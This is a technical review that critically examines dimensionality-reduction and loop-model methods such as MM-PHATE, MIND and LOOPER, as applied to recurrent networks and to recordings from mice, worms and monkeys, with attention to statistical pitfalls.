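A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as a parameter crosses a critical value. Xie and colleagues simulated one called a Hopf bifurcation, in which the distance r from the origin and the angle θ follow

dr/dt = μr − r³ and dθ/dt = 1

The state spirals into a fixed point at the origin when μ is below zero and settles on a limit cycle of radius √μ when μ is above zero. Six simulated units followed a system in which μ rose from −1 to 2 over the "epochs", and four followed one in which μ stayed at −1. The correct answer was known because the data came from this simulation rather than from a network in training.

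MM-PHATE placed the epochs after the bifurcation on a single loop, while PCA, t-SNE, Isomap, LLE and UMAP produced loops that grew as μ increased. Xie and colleagues regard this growth as a nuisance that hides the shared cycle, although the cycle's radius does grow.

Preprocessing may explain much of this difference. Standardising a unit's activity removes its overall size before MM-PHATE computes distances. For the other methods, Xie and colleagues describe centring the data but not rescaling it. Running PCA on the standardised activities would show how much MM-PHATE's graph adds.

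MM-PHATE also drew a separate path for each of the six units, although Xie and colleagues had made those units by copying one signal and adding a little independent noise to each copy. Standardisation would remove any differences in gain or offset, so the six paths do not represent six kinds of dynamics. Xie and colleagues count the separate paths in the method's favour, but its links from each unit to itself encourage such paths anyway. In a trained network, a researcher could easily mistake these paths for evidence that the units have different roles.

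A second set of simulations compared the Hopf system with a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable fixed point splits into two. MM-PHATE separated the two systems, and still did so when a smooth distortion moved each state (x, y) to (x + 0.15xy, y + 0.15x²). In a control, both groups followed the same Hopf trajectories and only one group was distorted. MM-PHATE separated those groups too, although both still had the loop. Two separate groups in an MM-PHATE plot are therefore not enough to show that their dynamics differ.

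### Expansion and compression during training

Xie and colleagues then trained an LSTM with 20 units to identify which of eight directions a macaque was reaching in, using recordings from the monkey's somatosensory cortex. The data set, Area2Bump, has 193 trials of 600 time steps. The network trained for 200 epochs and reached 74 per cent accuracy on validation data.

To describe the embedding, they measured the spread of the 20 points for each moment, one per unit, and called it intra-step entropy. A rise is an expansion, in which the units' responses become more varied, and a fall is a compression. Intra-step entropy does not directly estimate how much information the network carries.

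The entropy barely changed for about 30 epochs. Between epochs 30 and 50, it fell at early time steps and rose at late ones, while accuracy began to improve. Entropy then rose at most time steps until about epoch 90, when validation accuracy levelled off and the network began to overfit. After that, entropy kept rising at early steps but fell at late ones. Xie and colleagues infer that useful information moved towards the later steps, while the early steps gained variability unrelated to the reach direction.

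They checked this without the embedding. A linear decoder trained on the hidden state at each time step improved steadily over training at late steps, but at early steps its accuracy on test data peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then declined. Estimates of the information individual units carried about the direction were also higher at late steps. These results support the claim about where the information was, but they don't show that the network needed it there. The network's readout receives the LSTM's output from all 600 steps at once, so the LSTM could answer correctly without carrying information forward to the end.

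They also set part of the input to zero and measured the network's accuracy. Late in training, the network reached moderate accuracy with either the early or the late part of the sequence alone, well below its accuracy with the full sequence. This suggests that the network used both parts, but its training had not included long runs of zeros, and this unfamiliar input could have lowered its accuracy further.

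Another network, a 30-unit LSTM, learned to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone motion data. It reached 84 per cent validation accuracy after 1,000 epochs. As accuracy jumped around epoch 7, the embedded points reversed their average direction of movement through a sequence. Later in training, entropy at the late time steps levelled off and then fell while validation performance improved. Xie and colleagues interpret this fall as useful compression.

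Late-step entropy also fell in the reaching network, but there it came with overfitting, so a fall in entropy alone does not show whether a network has overfit. Xie and colleagues suggest that the motion data are easier to compress, since 6 principal components explain 95 per cent of the variance, compared with 35 for the reaching data. This is plausible, but two networks trained on different tasks are not enough to test it.

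The simulations were meant to show that entropy in the embedding tracks the underlying dynamics. For intra-step entropy, MM-PHATE matched the simulated system better than PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. A second measure, inter-step entropy, describes how far a single unit's points spread across time steps. Xie and colleagues report that at the bifurcation this entropy rose in the simulated system but fell in the MM-PHATE embedding, yet they describe this as recovering the trend. The simulations therefore provide little support for interpreting inter-step entropy in trained networks.

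Sorting the reaching network's units by inter-step entropy gave clusters of 12 and 8. A network built from the units that distinguished time steps more strongly was much more accurate than one built from the rest. This result is more convincing than the picture alone because the test could have failed, but the unequal cluster sizes complicate the comparison.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained 100-unit LSTMs on the reaching data after randomly reassigning the labels of some classes. As they shuffled more classes, the trajectories in the embedding became more tangled, and intra-step entropy at the end of training fell and varied less over time. The embedding therefore reflects whether there is a real rule to learn, without identifying the rule.

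### How the other embeddings compared

For the reaching network, Xie and colleagues found that PCA and Isomap mostly showed a gradual drift over training, while t-SNE mostly reflected differences between time steps and broke up the epochs. They also measured what share of each point's nearest neighbours in the original data remained neighbours in the embedding.

| Neighbours compared | Number | MM-PHATE | PCA | t-SNE | Isomap | LLE | UMAP |
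|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different units at one moment | 5 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Different units at one moment | 15 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One unit at different times | 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One unit at different times | 40 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Each unit has only 19 possible neighbours, so picking 5 at random would score 0.26 on average, and picking 15 would score 0.79. Isomap, LLE and UMAP were therefore close to chance at preserving neighbouring units, and MM-PHATE was not far above chance at 15 neighbours. PCA and t-SNE matched MM-PHATE at 15 neighbours in a second comparison, which did not include Isomap.

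MM-PHATE links only two kinds of pair, and these are the same two kinds of neighbour used in this test. The results show that it does what Xie and colleagues built it to do, but a general-purpose method has to place every pair of points. Isomap also ran on a smaller sample of epochs and time steps because it needs so much memory. The scores do not measure how well each method recovers a manifold of hidden states, since none of the methods embedded hidden states here.

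### Mice that count towers

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. In an experiment published in 2021, neuroscientists investigated whether the hippocampus combines this map of places with a quantity that the animal has to remember. Seven mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze while towers appeared at random on the left and right walls. At the end, each mouse had to turn towards the side with more towers. The quantity to remember, called the accumulated evidence, is the difference between the two counts so far.

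The experimenters recorded neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, by imaging the calcium signals that accompany their activity. About 29 per cent of the neurons carried significant information about the combination of position and evidence. Another 16 per cent carried significant information only about position, and 6 per cent only about evidence. About 90 per cent of the first group carried more information about the combination than about either variable alone.

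To study the neurons together, the experimenters used MIND, which Low and Lewallen introduced in *Probing variability in a cognitive map using manifold inference from neural dynamics*. According to Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, MIND treats the activity as a trajectory on a curved manifold defined by the network's possible states and the dynamics between them. It therefore uses the order in which states occur as well as their positions.

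Four to six dimensions described the activity well. Position and evidence each changed in an orderly way across the embedding, and the arrangement was similar in different mice. In an easier version of the task, used earlier in training, towers appeared on only one side. The estimated dimension for this version was 4.2 in four mice, significantly lower than in the full task. This fits the idea that harder tasks need more dimensions, but the mice also had less experience at that stage.

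Position and evidence account for only two dimensions. View angle could account for another, but it is also a possible confound, because a mouse about to turn left may already be looking left. The experimenters therefore predicted the manifold coordinates from view angle together with either the true evidence or shuffled evidence. The true evidence gave better predictions (P = 0.016). This is the smallest P value the test can produce with seven animals, so the predictions must have improved in every mouse. Adding running velocity to position also improved the predictions, but adding elapsed time did not improve them significantly.

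### Held-out trials, held-out neurons and the video

The experimenters tested the embedding on data they had not used to fit it. In one test, they left out a whole trial, used the others to learn a map from the activity to the manifold coordinates and back, and then reconstructed the missing trial. They scored the reconstruction by its correlation with the recorded activity, averaged over ten held-out trials. An embedding that fitted only the noise in the training trials would score poorly.

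In a stricter test, the experimenters removed one neuron before running MIND. They then learned how that neuron's activity depended on the coordinates computed from all the others, and used this to predict its activity in held-out trials. Success means that the neuron's activity depends on something the population shares. The shared signal could still be one that the neuron and the rest of the population both receive from elsewhere, such as the mouse's speed, and neither test shows that the mouse uses the signal to decide. Both tests also make predictions only within a single animal. Predicting activity in new animals would test whether the structure is common to all of them.

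*Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* reports that, in recordings from rats in a T-maze, position and speed could be decoded from a three-dimensional manifold, and more precisely from a nine-dimensional one. It tested this with a weaker split, dividing each session's data at random into two halves. If the split separated individual moments, many test points would have had near-duplicates in the training half, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. Leaving out whole trials avoids this problem.

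To control for visual input in the towers experiment, the experimenters also ran MIND on the pixels of the video that the mouse saw. This gave a low-dimensional manifold too, so finding one in the brain was not remarkable in itself. Brightness changed smoothly across the video manifold, but evidence showed no pattern, because a single image does not contain a count of earlier towers. The neural manifold had a clear pattern for evidence and none for brightness.

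This control rules out a circuit that merely copies the current image, like the network that copied a compass reading. It doesn't show that CA1 does the counting, because the manifold would look the same if another brain area kept the count and sent it to CA1.

### Seven algorithms on one recording

Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues ran seven algorithms on a CA1 recording from a much simpler task. A mouse ran around a circular track while the experimenters imaged 225 cells, 92 of which were place cells. PCA, multidimensional scaling, Isomap, LLE, Laplacian eigenmaps, t-SNE and UMAP all showed a loop that matched the track. Each method needed one coordinate to come close to its best decoding of position and two to come close to its best reconstruction of the activity. The intrinsic dimension was about two in every case. The main difference was that t-SNE and UMAP reconstructed the activity somewhat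 better from a few coordinates.

A loop does not fit on a line, but one coordinate can appear nearly enough to decode position because the score was the correlation between true and decoded position, which can be high even when the coordinate is ambiguous. If the coordinate is sin θ and position runs from −180 to 180 degrees, the correlation is 0.78, although almost every value of the coordinate corresponds to two places on the track. The estimated intrinsic dimension of two is also one more than a loop needs. Noise could account for the difference, but the estimate also depends on the range of distances used, which Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues chose separately for each data set.

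The algorithms differed more on the other recordings. Using two coordinates, PCA and multidimensional scaling best decoded a monkey's reach target from motor cortex activity just before the reach. t-SNE and UMAP did best on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of mice that were running, turning, rearing and drinking. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues also warn that methods which produce clear pictures may distort the geometry a researcher later wants to measure.

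When seven algorithms all find a loop, the loop probably does not depend on the details of any one of them. However, all seven were run on the same recording, so their results are all subject to its noise and gaps.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Suppose a researcher tries seven algorithms with four neighbourhood sizes each, and plots every pair among the first five coordinates. That gives 280 plots, or 2,800 if each is coloured by each of ten candidate variables in turn. If 1 per cent looked orderly by accident, there would be 28 to choose from. Many of the plots would be near-copies, so the number of independent chances is smaller. But a reader who sees only the best plot cannot tell how many others there were.

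Slowly changing variables are more likely to match a plot by accident. In a maze, position, elapsed time and closeness to the reward all increase during a trial, so a plot coloured by any of them would look orderly. The towers experiment addresses this by comparing position with and without time. Another safeguard is to colour the plot with the same variable from a different trial, which keeps the variable's slow change but breaks its link to the activity.

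Held-out data reveal a map that has fitted noise, but if a researcher compares many methods on the same held-out trials and reports the best one, its score will tend to be too high because those trials were used to choose it. A third set of trials, unused until every choice is final, would correct this. Holding out whole animals would be better still, but they are scarce. If the experimenters had used three of their seven mice to choose the analysis, the test that gave P = 0.016 could not have given a value below 0.125 with the other four.

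Xie and colleagues made one such choice when they divided the reaching sequences into early and late parts at step 350, because the entropy trends diverged there. They then used the same boundary to summarise the decoder results and to remove parts of the input. The decoder results could still have contradicted the entropy, and those for each time step show the same trend. But the timing of the phases is less secure, because Xie and colleagues could see the accuracy curves when they interpreted the entropy. They also interpreted the compact embedding of another type of recurrent network as a possible sign of its better performance, and the chaotic embedding of a simple recurrent network as a sign of its worse performance. In a blind test, someone would rank new networks from their embeddings before seeing their accuracy.

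Xie and colleagues published the method in a journal in 2026 and say they added the wider set of bifurcation simulations to address reviewers' concerns. Adding a test later does not make it invalid. But they also chose the strength of the distortion and how the simulated units would respond, so the simulations show that the method can work under those conditions, not how often it works.

A researcher can reduce these choices by naming the variable in advance. *Manifold Inference by Maximising Information* (2025) does this for recordings from CA1, fitting a flat projection of the activity that shares as much information as possible with a chosen variable. The projection will look orderly with respect to that variable partly because of the fitting, so only new data can show whether the relationship is real. The method also cannot discover a variable that nobody has named.

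With trained networks, a researcher can keep that chance and still run a clean test. They can explore one network freely, record the algorithm, its settings, the coordinates and the colours, and then train twenty more networks from different random starting weights. If the same pattern appears in most of them without further adjustment, the choices made while exploring the first network no longer explain it.

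## Prediction tests of loop models built from asymmetric diffusion maps

An embedding gives the positions of hidden states but does not predict where the system will go next. Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, built a diffusion map whose random walk follows the order of a recording, then reduced it to a few loops that they could simulate. They tested the simulation on worms not used to build it. A later version, LOOPER, works on trained recurrent networks, and its loops predicted which mistakes one network would make on new inputs.

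### A walk centred on the next state

Asymmetric diffusion map modelling starts with delay vectors because recordings miss much of what determines an animal's next state. Each vector D(t) contains every neuron's activity and its rate of change, at the current moment and at five earlier moments about 4 seconds apart. With 15 neurons, each vector has 15 × 2 × 6 = 180 numbers.

An ordinary diffusion map links D(t) to the vectors near it. Brennan and Proekt link it to the vectors near its successor:

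k(t, j) = exp(−‖D(t+1) − D(j)‖² / 2σ²)

They compute this for the 12 nearest neighbours of D(t+1) and set every other entry to zero. Dividing each row by its sum then gives a one-way transition matrix M. If the only neighbour were D(t+1) itself, the random walker would replay the recording frame by frame. With 12 neighbours, the walker can cross to another moment when the activity was similar and continue from there.

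The bandwidth σ adapts to local noise. Its square is proportional to the product of the activity's standard deviations in 12-frame windows around D(t) and D(t+1), so the walker spreads further where the activity varies more.

Because M is asymmetric, it can have complex eigenvalues, as the directed ring did. Each complex eigenvalue λ = |λ|e^(iφ) describes a rotation that turns by the angle φ and shrinks by the factor |λ| at each step. Brennan and Proekt take the one with the largest |λ|, whose rotation fades most slowly. They use the angle of its eigenvector at each moment as the phase θ. At three frames a second, for example, a 30-second cycle corresponds to a φ of 4 degrees. With |λ| = 0.99, about 40 per cent of the rotation's amplitude remains after a full cycle, compared with 1 per cent for |λ| = 0.95.

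States on different loops can have the same phase, so each state also needs a loop label α. To find the labels, Brennan and Proekt raise M to higher powers until at least a quarter of the entries in each row are nonzero, then compare the rows. Two moments on the same loop have similar rows apart from a delay, so they shift one row in time and keep the highest correlation. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the moments into loops.

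Each combination of loop and phase becomes a bin. The researcher counts how often the recording moves from one bin to another, which gives a much smaller transition matrix that can be used to simulate paths through the bins. Replacing each bin on a simulated path with that bin's average activity turns the path back into neural activity.

### Predicting when other worms will switch

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify many of them individually. Brennan and Proekt used recordings that Kato and colleagues had published in 2015, of 107 to 131 neurons in each of five worms. Only 15 neurons were reliably identified in all five. A small chamber held the worms still, so their "motor commands" are patterns of activity that accompany forward or backward crawling in a moving worm.

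PCA works well on one worm at a time. *Generalizable Machine Learning in Neuroscience Using Graph Neural Networks* reports that in the original analysis, three components captured about 65 per cent of the variation, and the activity traced cycles in all five worms. But when Brennan and Proekt projected the 15 neurons shared by all the worms onto common components, they found no meaningful structure, which they attribute to consistent differences between individuals. During backward crawling, for example, the neuron RIML followed a different pattern in each worm, and its average across worms resembled none of them. Its pattern during dorsal turns was similar in every worm, however, so the experimenters probably hadn't misidentified the neuron.

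Decoding failed across worms too. Brennan and Proekt averaged the activity at the start of some backward episodes to make a template, then looked for matches in other episodes. This worked within each worm, even with only 15 neurons, but a template from four worms did no better than chance on the fifth.

The loop model did transfer to a new worm. When built from four worms, it correctly identified the fifth worm's motor command 81 per cent of the time (the median across bins), compared with 83 per cent when all five worms contributed to the model. However, Brennan and Proekt placed the fifth worm in the model by assigning each of its delay vectors to the nearest bin, so a simple nearest-neighbour decoder using the same delay vectors might have transferred as well. The comparison with the failed template, which used only a snapshot of activity, doesn't separate the benefit of the loops from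 that of the longer history.

For the main test, Brennan and Proekt used 11 worms from a study published two years later. These worms shared between 8 and 13 neurons with the model. Whenever a new worm's activity entered one of several bins late in backward crawling, the simulation predicted how long it would take to switch to the forward command. The predictions reached up to 30 seconds ahead and correlated with the observed times at 0.74. A rival method, based only on the usual length of backward episodes and how long the current one had lasted, was significantly worse and consistently predicted the switch too early.

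The neural state therefore carried information about the coming switch that the timing of past behaviour did not. But the correlation of 0.74 was computed from bin averages, so it overstates how well the model predicts a single switch. The comparison model also used no neural activity. A regression from the same delay vectors would have been a stronger baseline, and would have tested whether the loops themselves improve the prediction.

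The test could also be circular, because a neuron called AVA largely defines the forward and backward commands. In the new worms, Brennan and Proekt defined a backward command as AVA activity above a threshold. To check that the model wasn't simply extrapolating AVA's activity, they removed the neuron from the model and from the data used to place the new worms in it. The predictions still matched the observed times, with an R² of 0.8.

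The simulation also reproduced the durations of commands and bouts of backward crawling over periods of more than 100 seconds, although each model step covers only about a third of a second. A model built from RIML alone was about 75 per cent as informative about these durations as the 15-neuron model, even though RIML differed between worms. A model built from ALA, a neuron with little role in crawling, was not predictive.

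### Why one eigenvalue was not enough

Brennan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *One dimensional approximations of neuronal dynamics reveal computational strategy*, found that the eigenvector step failed in more complicated systems, because each complex eigenvalue describes rotation at a single speed. Suppose a network has two separate loops, one taking 20 steps and the other 50. The first needs an eigenvalue with an angle of 18 degrees, and the second needs one with an angle of 7.2 degrees. An eigenvector for the first loop is zero everywhere on the second, so it gives those states no phase. If the network occasionally moves between the loops, the eigenvector's values on the second loop are small instead of zero, but these values still don't track progress around that loop.

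LOOPER drops the eigenvectors and clusters the transition matrix directly. Brennan and Proekt (2020), in *LOOPER*, give the equations for an early version. The first step is a distance that depends on both position and direction of movement:

D = 1 − (1 − P_x)(1 − P_v)

P_x is the difference in position and P_v is the difference in direction, each divided by the largest such difference from that state. If both are 0.1, D is 0.19. If the positions are almost identical but the directions are as different as possible, D is 1.

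LOOPER also measures local noise. For each state, it finds the k nearest neighbours, adds the states one step before and after each of them, and computes the standard deviation of every variable across all these states. It then expresses differences in units of those standard deviations. The neighbours must be separated by a minimum time so that they come from different passes through the region and consecutive states don't crowd out states from other trials.

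The transition matrix starts out symmetric because LOOPER gives each pair of states the smaller of its two one-way similarities. After normalising the matrix and raising it to a power, LOOPER restores the direction of time by replacing each state's transition probabilities with those of the state that followed it.

Two rounds of clustering reduce this matrix to a set of loops. The first merges states whose rows are highly correlated, meaning that walkers leaving them go to the same places next. More clusters preserve more of the original matrix but make the model larger, so LOOPER chooses the number that best balances accuracy and size. It compares the full and reduced matrices over several steps because states that lead to similar places after one step can lead to different places later.

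In the second round, LOOPER looks for repeated sequences of clusters. From each cluster, it finds the shortest route back to the same cluster, where the length of a transition is one divided by the number of times it occurred. This favors frequent transitions, even when the route has more steps. Two transitions seen ten times each have a total length of 0.2, shorter than a single transition seen four times, at 0.25. LOOPER then merges similar loops and keeps the number of loops that best reproduces the data.

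In an experiment with separate trials, the recorded activity may never return to its starting point. LOOPER then adds an artificial state that links the end of every trial to the beginning of another. A loop in such a model is the common path of a group of trials and does not imply a limit cycle.

### A network that learned a shortcut

Brennan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a task previously given to monkeys. The monkey feels two vibrations on its fingertip, three seconds apart, and reports whether the second frequency was higher or lower than the first. The network was an LSTM with 100 units, each with an output and a memory cell, so its hidden state had 200 numbers. At every step, the researchers added noise to the input and to the hidden state. The hidden-state noise was about 4 per cent of that state's usual variation.

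The first frequency was 10, 20 or 40. A second frequency of 15 was higher if it followed 10 and lower if it followed 20, so the network had to distinguish 10 from 20. But 25 appeared only after 20, and 30 only after 40. Once the network had determined that the first frequency was 20 or 40, it needed only the second to get every training trial right.

LOOPER's model contained this shortcut. The network's trajectories split into three groups after the first vibration, but the groups for 20 and 40 merged before the second one arrived. If the network treats 20 and 40 alike, its answers to four new pairs follow:

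| First frequency | Second frequency | Correct answer | Answer if 20 and 40 are confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | lower | higher |
| 20 | 30 | higher | lower |
| 40 | 15 | lower | lower |
| 20 | 50 | higher | higher |

The network gave the predicted answers on 99 per cent of trials, including the two that were wrong. Random noise would have produced inconsistent mistakes. A simulation of the LOOPER model made the same errors. When the researchers changed the training pairs so that every first frequency shared a second frequency with another first frequency, a new network kept all three groups apart and answered the new pairs correctly. LOOPER found no such trajectories in an untrained network.

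This is a stronger test than predicting more activity of the kind already recorded, because the new pairs put the network in situations that the model had never covered. However, only three results were possible. The network had to separate 10 from 20, so it could keep all three frequencies apart, merge 40 with 20, or merge 40 with 10. A researcher could have worked out these options from the training pairs, without any hidden states, but LOOPER identified which one this network had learned.

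Brennan and colleagues report that some training runs merged 10 with 40. Those networks would allow a sharper test. Given 40 and then 15, a network that confuses 40 with 20 should correctly answer "lower", while one that confuses 40 with 10 should answer "higher". If the merged loops correctly predicted the answers of many networks of both kinds, a lucky guess about one network would no longer plausibly explain the result.

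### Information lost, or kept and not used

Brennan and colleagues interpret merged loops as forgotten information and separate loops as remembered information. The shortcut network complicates this interpretation because demixed PCA, a supervised method that looks for directions separating known conditions, still found a statistically significant difference between 20 and 40 during the delay.

Both findings can be right, because a statistical test pools many trials, while only one is available to the network at a time. Suppose the two groups of states differ by one standard deviation of the noise. A decoder that sees a single state picks the right group 69 per cent of the time at best. With 50 trials in each group, the averages differ by five standard errors, which is highly significant even though the difference is too small to be of much use in any one trial.

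The errors on new pairs show that the network did not use the difference, but not whether the noise had destroyed it. The network could have kept a clear record of the first frequency that its later processing did not use. Testing a decoder on single trials just before the second vibration would help to distinguish these explanations. Accuracy near chance would support forgetting, and high accuracy would mean the information was still there.

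LOOPER can also merge states that the network treats differently. Suppose two groups of states differ by five noise standard deviations in one of 200 equally noisy variables and not in the others. A readout of that variable would identify the group correctly 99.4 per cent of the time. But noise across all 200 variables adds an average of 400 noise variances to the squared distance between two states, with a standard deviation of 40, and the difference between the groups adds only 25. A state's nearest neighbours would therefore come from both groups. Reducing the data to its leading principal components first, as Brennan and colleagues do for some recordings, would lower the noise but might also remove the variable.

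The opposite error can occur in the heading network, where a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores the direction of a turn. Delay vectors already separate identical hidden states with different histories, and LOOPER's distance also includes the direction of movement. LOOPER may therefore assign left and right turns through the same state to different loops.

The number of neighbours also affects which loops merge. In the 2020 preprint, Brennan and Proekt recommend setting it close to the number of times each condition repeats. Too few neighbours leave similar trajectories separate, and too many merge everything. They used 7 neighbours for the recurrent networks, with 10 trials per condition. Beier, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction with Diffusion Maps in Practice* that preprocessing, parameter settings and the choice of components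 all significantly influence the manifold that a diffusion map returns, and this applies here too. To support a claim about forgetting, a merger should persist over a range of neighbour counts chosen before anyone tests the new inputs.

### A monkey and a network with the same branches

Brennan and colleagues also applied LOOPER to recordings of 179 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the vibration task. The monkeys' activity split into three paths after the first vibration, and each path split in two after the second. The network trained on the modified pairs showed the same pattern. Held-out monkey data fell on the expected path 96 per cent of the time.

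The activity itself looked quite different in the two systems. Even after canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-matching linear combinations of two data sets, the shared signals explained only 25 per cent of the variance in the monkey data and 51 per cent in the network.

Brennan and colleagues fitted a separate model to each system, with different settings, and found that the models branched in the same way. They describe this as one model that generalises across systems, but neither model predicted the other system's activity. The worm study came closer to a shared model, because it used a single set of bins for every animal, but it relied on identifying the same neurons in each worm.

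The matching branches are also largely to be expected, because any system that remembers three frequencies and then makes a two-way comparison will pass through three groups and then six, unless it drops the first frequency as soon as it has an answer. The match is evidence that both systems kept the first frequency until the comparison, but it is weak evidence of how they compared the two frequencies. A network that subtracts one frequency from the other could branch in exactly the same way as one that looks up each pair in a memorised table.

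The monkey data also favoured separate paths. The experimenters had recorded only a few neurons at a time, so Brennan and Proekt built artificial trials by averaging recordings from many sessions with the same pair of frequencies. Averaging within a condition reduces its variation and makes it easier to distinguish from the others. They acknowledge in the preprint that this step introduced information about the stimuli. They also show that, with other settings, the paths after the second vibration grouped by the monkey's response instead of forming six separate paths.

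Brennan and colleagues infer from the shortcut that monkeys and recurrent networks learn differently, since the monkeys' activity kept all three frequencies apart even though the same pairs allowed a network to merge two of them. But they selected the six pairs with the most recorded trials. If the monkeys had also practised on other pairs, the shortcut may not have worked during their training.

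### What the prediction scores measure

To reconstruct activity, LOOPER replaces every observed state with the average of its bin. The reconstructions had an R² of 0.99 for the recurrent networks and 0.97 for the monkeys, so the bins preserve most of the variance. But enough bins could do that for almost any data, whether or not the states form loops.

To test prediction, Brennan and colleagues built each model on half of the data, matched one moment from the other half to the nearest bin, and ran the model from there without further observations.

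| System | Steps predicted | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 40 | 0.98 |
| Monkey prefrontal cortex | 19 | 0.95 |
| Mouse, electrical response to visual stimuli | 50 | 0.79 |
| Human brain scans | 20 | 0.62 |

No task stimuli arrived during these periods, so the predictions did not test how the systems respond to input. For the three animal data sets, the targets were also averages over several trials, which are smoother than single trials. On single monkey trials, the mean correlation was 0.775. An even simpler method might do well on this test by replaying the average of the training trials that most resemble the starting state.

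The scans came from people who watched moving shapes and judged whether the shapes were interacting socially. LOOPER's paths separated about 5 seconds before the response and identified the answer with about 95 per cent accuracy. But each "trial" averaged 60 people who gave the same answer, so the result concerns differences between groups and does not show that LOOPER can predict one person's decision.

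Brennan and colleagues also compared LOOPER with conventional hidden Markov models, whose states and transitions are fitted to make the recorded data as probable as possible. The two methods reconstructed and predicted activity about equally well. Accurate prediction is therefore evidence that a model has captured regularities in the data, but it does not show that loops are the right description of them.

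LOOPER did much better at reading the task condition from the model's state. Some of this advantage may come from size, since LOOPER's model of the recurrent network had 300 states and the hidden Markov model had 66. The score also measures agreement with the intended solution. During the delay, a system that remembers the first frequency can narrow six conditions to two, so the target was 50 per cent. A correct model of the shortcut network would miss that target, because the network no longer distinguishes 20 from 40. The errors on new pairs are better evidence for the loops than this score, because they depend on what the network did rather than what the task's designers expected.

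### Computations that do not fit a set of loops

LOOPER is based on the assumption that, because of noise, only one-dimensional paths are useful for storing information. On a sheet of parallel trajectories, noise builds up across the sheet, as it does along a line attractor, and gradually mixes the trajectories. Brennan and Proekt simulated 50 runs from each of five starting positions on such a sheet. Within a few steps, their accuracy in telling the starting positions apart fell below the monkeys' 95 per cent accuracy on the task.

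How quickly this happens depends on the amount of noise. Suppose a network stores values 0.25 apart, and noise makes them drift with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step. After 100 steps the standard deviation is 0.1, and a decoder can distinguish two neighbouring values 89 per cent of the time. With half the noise, it succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. A trained network with little noise can therefore keep a graded value for a whole trial. In Pollock and Jazayeri's colour-memory networks, a continuous ring produced smaller errors than two fixed points but larger errors than six fixed points.

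Brennan and Proekt also argue for loops by assuming that the distribution of states stays constant during a recording. As much activity must then flow into each region as out of it, so any net flow has to circulate. But circulating flow need not form closed loops. If a network advances two angles at constant speeds whose ratio is √2, its trajectory winds around a torus and never returns to its starting point, even though the distribution of states can stay constant. Chaotic motion is not necessarily an obstacle, since LOOPER reconstructed a noisy simulation of the chaotic Lorenz system with a mean correlation of 0.96.

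Enough loops can approximate a surface, but the number needed grows quickly with the manifold's dimension. To distinguish 20 levels in every direction, a model needs about 20 parallel paths for a surface and 400 for a three-dimensional manifold. With ten repeats of each path, 400 paths require 4,000 trials. In navigation, or in a task where evidence arrives at random times, few trials repeat closely enough to form bundles. Brennan and colleagues accept that their approximation may fail on open-ended tasks, and suggest that MIND, the method used in the towers experiment, may reveal more about spatial navigation.

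Researchers could test where the approximation fails by using networks with known flow. Symmetric connections, as in Hopfield's model of associative memory, are too restrictive for this purpose because they limit a network to gradient-like dynamics, in which the state moves downhill and cannot keep circulating. *Drift-Diffusion Matching* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely, 2026) instead embeds dynamics in the manifolds of networks with asymmetric connections. A researcher could build one network that circulates around a few loops and another that winds around a torus, then check whether LOOPER's predictions are worse for the second.

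## Comparing the geometry with the network's equations

LOOPER has to estimate the dynamics from recorded trajectories. For an artificial network, a researcher doesn't need this estimate, because the update rule gives the next state from any hidden state, including those that no trial reached. The researcher can therefore check whether a ring or a line in an embedding corresponds to anything in the dynamics.

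### Searching for fixed points

Let F(h) = f(W h + U x + b) be the update under a constant input x. A fixed point satisfies F(h) = h. Researchers usually look for one by starting from a visited state and adjusting it to reduce

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

which is zero only at a fixed point. They repeat the search from many starting states and for each input in the task.

Running the network forward would be simpler than minimising q, but it finds only attractors. A simulated trajectory almost never ends at a saddle, because nearby states approach it along some directions and leave along others. Saddles matter because they often mark the boundary between two decisions. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, warn that finding every fixed point of a large network remains difficult. They cite another search technique that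 found a rather different set of fixed points than minimising q did.

Near a fixed point, the network is approximately linear. A small displacement δ from the fixed point becomes approximately Jδ after one step, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at that point. Displacements along an eigenvector of J shrink if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. An eigenvalue of 0.8 halves a displacement in about 3 steps, and one of 0.99 halves it in about 69. On an exact line attractor, one eigenvalue of J is 1 at every point.

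A network with a single unit is enough to show how this works:

h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t) + u)

With no input (u = 0), the fixed points are 0 and ±0.86. The slope of the update is 1.5 at 0, so small displacements grow there, and about 0.4 at ±0.86, where they shrink. The unstable point at 0 separates the states that go to 0.86 from those that go to −0.86. An input of u = 0.1 moves this boundary to −0.21, so a state that starts at 0 goes to the upper fixed point. With an input of −0.1, the boundary is at 0.21 and the same state goes to the lower fixed point.

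Trained networks rarely contain an exact line of fixed points, so researchers also accept "slow points", where q falls below a threshold they choose. They commonly treat a row of slow points as evidence for a line attractor.

### A line attractor reconsidered

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Marraffa, Krause, Mante and Haller, argues against using slow points, partly because the threshold for calling a point slow is subjective. The linear approximation also fails at a slow point because the state there is already moving. At 0.001 units per step, the state moves 0.1 units in 100 steps, which may be further than the displacement under study. Even at a true fixed point, a linear approximation holds only in a region that contains no other isolated fixed point, so it cannot describe a choice between two.

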